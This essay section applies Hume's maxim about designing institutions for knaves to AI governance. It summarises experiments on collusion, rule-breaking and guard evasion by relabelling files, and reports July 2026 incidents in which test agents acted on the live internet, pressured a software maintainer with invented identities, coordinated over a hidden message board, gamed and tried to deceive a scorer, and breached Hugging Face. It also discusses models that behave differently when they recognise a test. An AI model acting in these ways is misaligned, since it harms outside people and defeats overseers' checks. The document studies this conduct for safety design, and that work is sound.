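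Making audits mandatory doesn't make the auditors independent. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a private interest in being easy to please. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a similar interest in not reading the audit report closely. Hume's test is to ask what interest each of them has apart from the public's, and whether somebody else has both the power and a reason to object. In a federal country, state legislators can provide this check because they don't owe their positions to the national government. Federal officials can object if a state uses its audits to extract favours from companies.

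## Tests and incidents involving AI systems

Several researchers have compared how the same AI models behave under different rules, mostly in small simulated games. The incidents of July 2026 involved more capable systems and real targets, but nobody had designed them as comparisons.

### Enforced rules and written principles

Pierucci and colleagues tested their scheme of warnings, fines and suspensions in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much of two goods to produce in every round. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. Earlier research had found that, even when nobody suggests it, each firm tends to take over one good and leave the other to its rival, so customers lose the benefit of competition.

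Some pairs of firms played with no rule against collusion or market division. Others had written instructions that forbade both. The rest faced enforcement by a program that monitored output and market shares. It warned a firm whose figures looked collusive, then fined it between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend it as a last resort. Each arrangement had 90 runs across six pairings of models. Market division was severe in 45 runs without rules, 40 with written instructions and 5 with enforcement. In all six pairings, it was milder on average under enforcement.

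The program took action in 81 of the 90 enforced runs and imposed 427 fines, so it worked largely by punishing firms rather than deterring them from the start. These fines were much heavier than the one in Bonn. A defender of Hume would expect strong enforcement to restrain profit-seeking agents, as it did here.

It is less clear how much customers would have gained. The program fined firms for specialising in one good and for dominating it, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two things. A firm could therefore improve its score by making a little more of its second good while prices stayed high. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower under enforcement than without rules, which may reflect more competition, but part of that fall may be the fines themselves.

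The written prohibition had no consistent effect. On a scale of collusion from 0 to 4, it lowered the average for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so the increase is weak evidence that a prohibition can increase collusion.

Written rules did much better in another experiment. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave models a task involving a confidential file. A model could keep the work inside its own organisation or send the file to an outside specialist. Sending it out required approval and earned 10 points, or 9 if the model asked for approval first. The simplest inside route earned 2 to 10 points depending on the version, so the temptation varied. Four families of models completed a total of 384 episodes under each arrangement.

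| What governed the model | Episodes in which it broke the rule | Episodes in which it finished the task properly |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permissions | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permissions | 0 | 367 |

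The detailed rule probably worked here because obeying it was easy. A model that asked for approval gave up one point at most, while the firms in the market would have had to give up profits they were meant to maximise. The rule was also very specific, stating that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction.

The better guard also prevented every violation. The detailed written rule had done this by changing what the models tried to do, but the guard only blocked their attempts. Models still tried to break the rule in 51 of the 384 episodes, and the guard stopped them each time. In 44 of those 51 episodes, they went on to finish the task properly.

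This could be crowding out, in which a model that expects a guard to stop it restrains itself less. It could also be because the models received different information, since the detailed rule specified what was forbidden and the notice about the guard included much less detail. X therefore doesn't treat the results as a test of whether words or enforcement work better. None of the six arrangements combined the detailed rule with the better guard, although a developer would normally want both.

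The weaker guard failed because it relied on a label that the model could change. All 22 violations came from versions in which relabelling or reformatting a file could make it look unrestricted, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, committed 18 of them. Two of the four model families never got past this guard. The share of damage that a check prevents therefore depends on which model is being checked, and a designer who measured it on one model could badly overestimate it for another.

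X's second experiment is a closer parallel to crowding out. Four agents each asked for part of a shared supply of 100 units of computing power, and the system gave none of them more than 30. Only some agents could see this limit. Agents that needed less than 30 units and were pursuing their own payoff asked for exactly 30 in none of 256 requests when the limit was hidden, and in 7 of 256 when it was visible. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. The agents seem to have taken the limit as a suitable amount to ask for, much as parents in Haifa may have taken the fine as the price of being late. An extra sentence asking agents to request only what they needed brought both numbers down to zero.

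Good intentions without rules could also do harm. With no limit, copies of GPT-4.1 Mini used the supply at 99.7% efficiency when each pursued its own payoff, but only 82.5% when each pursued the welfare of all. Some reasoned that concern for everybody justified asking for more than their own task needed. This finding in X came only after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test.

### The same rule with different models

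In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) varied a single rule across 33,924 games. Three copies of a model hold 12 units of wealth between them, divided in various ways, and have up to three rounds to pay a required amount into a common fund. If they fall short at the end, all the remaining copies are eliminated. The rule that varies determines what happens if they fall short in an earlier round. One version eliminates nobody until the end. Each of the others eliminates one copy, either the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random or the loser of a vote.

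Changing the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Results from four of the seven models show how much the best rule varied.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
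| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A designer who supposed every model was a knave would have had no reason to expect this difference, and would still have needed to test each model under each rule.

Five of the seven models lost almost no agents under the rule that eliminates no one until the end. That rule comes closest to meeting Hume's test of a good constitution, because every agent shares the group's fate and so has a private interest that agrees with the common one. Even selfish agents could produce this result, since they might all contribute when everyone's survival depends on it, but they might also all hold back if each expects the others to hold back. Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under this rule, so a common interest didn't guarantee cooperation.

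The rule that eliminates the poorest agent encouraged the other agents to let that agent be eliminated. In one example, three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. The two richer agents can pay all 10, but if nobody pays in the first round, the poorest is eliminated and the other two still have to pay 10, so as a pair they gain nothing by waiting. Each holds back because paying too much could make it the poorest. Across the seven models, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of the games under this rule.

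To find out why, Chen ran one-round games with GPT-5.1 and removed the sentence that named the poorest agent as the loser, without changing the rule itself. The share of games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%, and Chen concludes that naming the loser causes the targeting. But the removed sentence also contained information that a selfish agent would use. A richer agent can safely hold back if it knows that the poorest will lose, but it has a reason to pay if it knows only that somebody will lose. In three-round games, Chen kept this information and removed only the dramatic wording, and the rate barely changed, from 87% to 84%. Ordinary self-interest could therefore explain much of the effect.

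The agents' self-interest came partly from their instructions, which told them to survive and become the richest. Giving them a cooperative goal reduced the rate from 87% to 68%. Like the experiment with the two firms, Chen's games mainly measure how agents with an assigned selfish goal respond to rules. They are much weaker evidence of what the same models would do if not given such a goal.

### Portraying AI as untrustworthy

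Frey worried that rules written for knaves would make people worse. The closest parallel for AI is that models may learn to behave badly from reading that AI behaves badly. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, choosing between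 a good action and a harmful one that would give it some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in another.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
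| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AI to the pretraining data raised the rate of harmful choices by only 6 percentage points in the situations the stories described, and had no effect in the others. Developers normally follow pretraining with further training in helpful and safe behaviour. After that stage, the model trained on these stories made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later, though some other ways of adding the documents did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

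Examples of good conduct had a much larger effect. They also helped in situations that the documents never mentioned, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. After the further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read these examples still made harmful choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. This supports the view that developers can influence a model's character cheaply, although choosing answers on a questionnaire is very different from acting well throughout a task with many steps.

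The model's case differs from crowding out in several ways. Frey's civil servant starts with a good motive, but a model in pretraining has no settled motive to lose, and nobody is controlling it. It learns what an "AI assistant" typically does, somewhat as an actor might learn a part from earlier performances. The closest human parallel is Herzog's account of people who conclude that everyone else is selfish. The remedy also differs, because a government cannot easily hide a distrustful law from the officials it governs, while a developer can design strict checks and still give the model mostly good examples to learn from.

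Researchers could test Frey's theory more closely by telling some agents that their operators monitor them because the operators expect cheating, and telling others that the same monitoring is routine. They would then compare how the two groups behave on a task that nobody monitors. If the first group behaved worse, the distrust itself would be causing harm.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a computer-security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities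 to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The overall rate was 8%, but rates differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and accounted for nine of the ten runs in which they occurred, which was 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs combined, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of several per cent. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

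AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see what the models could do at their most capable. Some instructions also contained errors that led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

This record fits the precautionary reading of Hume's maxim, in which checks are insurance, much better than the claim that AI systems are simply knaves. Most runs were clean, and the potential damage was concentrated in a few. The check described earlier loses 10 units of value on every run and prevents 80% of the damage from bad ones. If 8% of runs are bad, the check is worth having when a bad run would otherwise do more than about 156 units of damage. At the 21% rate for Mythos 5, the threshold falls to about 60. An attack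 on widely used software could easily do thousands of times as much damage as an ordinary run does good, so a designer doesn't need to think badly of most agents to want the check.

AISI had not restricted internet access because doing so would have made the test less realistic and might have hidden abilities that a real attacker could use. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, partly because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. In effect, the testers had relied on the models' good values. AISI now says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", which is close to the most modest version of the maxim for AI.

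However, AISI concludes that these agents acted as they did to complete the task they had been set. They were more like a partisan who breaks the rules for his side than a minister who wants a better salary, so they were not knaves in Hume's sense. A designer who looked only for signs of selfishness would have missed them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The same month, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

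The familiar figure of 700 attackers out of 1,200 agents covers only agents that had found the message board, and they were not typical. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered one another. The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, they would be only 3.5% of the total.

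The agents' main aim was to trick the program that scored their work. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers it would accept. But they believed it would also check the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days trying to disguise the cheating, alter the records or learn how the program worked. METR finds that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, so the agents' belief in a second check led them to do more damage. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the original cheat would have succeeded.

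The incentives help explain why the risk of being caught did not make the agents honest. Suppose an agent cares only about its score and earns 10 points for success and none for failure. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, and so does cheating that the scorer detects. Any chance of escaping detection therefore makes cheating the better choice. If the agent could instead earn 3 points for correctly reporting that the task was impossible, reporting would be the better choice unless cheating had more than a 30% chance of success. Hume's method of governing through interest requires an honest option worth choosing, which these agents lacked.

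Some of them also ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer reacted, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to do. This seems to fit Hume's observation that people will go further for a party than for themselves. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it seems, though, because agents who had already seen an illicit answer believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

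Hume claimed that people behave worse in groups than alone, but the breach does not clearly confirm this for AI agents. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of one agent finding a way in, although they knew it was outside their assigned tasks. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But several of these agents had tried to cheat before they had contact with other agents, so the group did not create their willingness to break rules and may only have given them the means. The reason agents most often gave for joining was to learn about the scorer, not to gain approval. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

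Testing Hume's claim would require a comparison with similar agents who worked alone. Törnberg notes that the agents on the board developed conventions of their own, which nobody had designed, and his proposal to study matched populations under different rules could include such informal practices. Researchers might assign copies of one model at random to three conditions, with the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks in each:

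- Some agents would work alone.
- Others would work alone but receive a file containing everything useful that a group had discovered.
- The rest would share a live message board.

If agents with the file misbehaved as often as those on the board, information would explain the difference between groups and individuals, but if those on the board behaved worse, being in a group would itself matter. The researchers could then vary whether anyone can trace an action to a particular agent, because Hume thought that sharing the blame weakens honour. They would need to count attempts as well as successes, since a group can succeed more often even if its members are no more willing to do wrong.

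They would also need many separate boards. Agents who read the same messages influence one another, so 1,200 agents on a single board are more like one observation than 1,200. If the agents on each board tended to all act the same way, twenty boards would provide about as much evidence as twenty independent agents.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes most of the breach to an internal OpenAI model that the company called highly persistent, and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Because the main model was unusual, other models might have used the same message board differently. Copies of a single model are also likely to find the same arguments convincing, so they could appear to be swayed by the group even if each would have reached the same conclusion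 alone.

Hume's test of separate interests applies to the investigators too. OpenAI decided the scope of the inquiry, which left out whether its safeguards had worked, and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that the wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and an investigator who discloses such pressures is more credible than one who doesn't. But a government that wanted to know whether the safeguards had failed would need an investigator whose access did not depend on OpenAI's consent.

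### Good conduct and the awareness of being tested

The record also includes good conduct. Under X's detailed rule, models attempted no violations in 384 episodes. In AISI's tests, agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs, and none tried to break out of the test environment into AISI's other systems. Greenblatt reports that even in the Hugging Face breach, agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

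Incident reports also give a poor idea of how common misconduct is, because organisations announce alarming cases and have less reason to announce a week in which nothing happened. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a second testing organisation that disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as AISI. AISI's report is unusually useful because it also gives the number of runs without misconduct.

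Developers' own assessments may be biased in the other direction. A company that tests its own model's values knows the model well and can examine it in ways that outsiders can't, but the company also wants to sell the model. Independent testers can repeat the company's tests and look for cases the company missed.

Independence does not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave differently when they infer that they are in a test. They also cite simulations in which leading models chose blackmail or deception to protect a goal, even while acknowledging that this broke their instructions. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks the rules in 8% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its testers will see misconduct in 0.8% of runs, a tenth of the rate they should expect when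 the model thinks the situation is real.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may do things to imaginary people that it would not do to real ones. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed, and that it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. Even if the agent was confused, the person maintaining the software project was real, so a designer would still want to prevent such an agent from reaching him. The confusion matters more for judging whether the agent has good values.

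The number of clean tests a developer needs depends on how much damage a failure would do. X's 384 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. If a violation would do 1,000 units of damage, the earlier check is worth having only when the rate is above 1.25%, so a developer with that record could reasonably do without it. At 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.125%, and the developer would need about 3,000 clean episodes before dropping the check. Clean tests are useful evidence only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.
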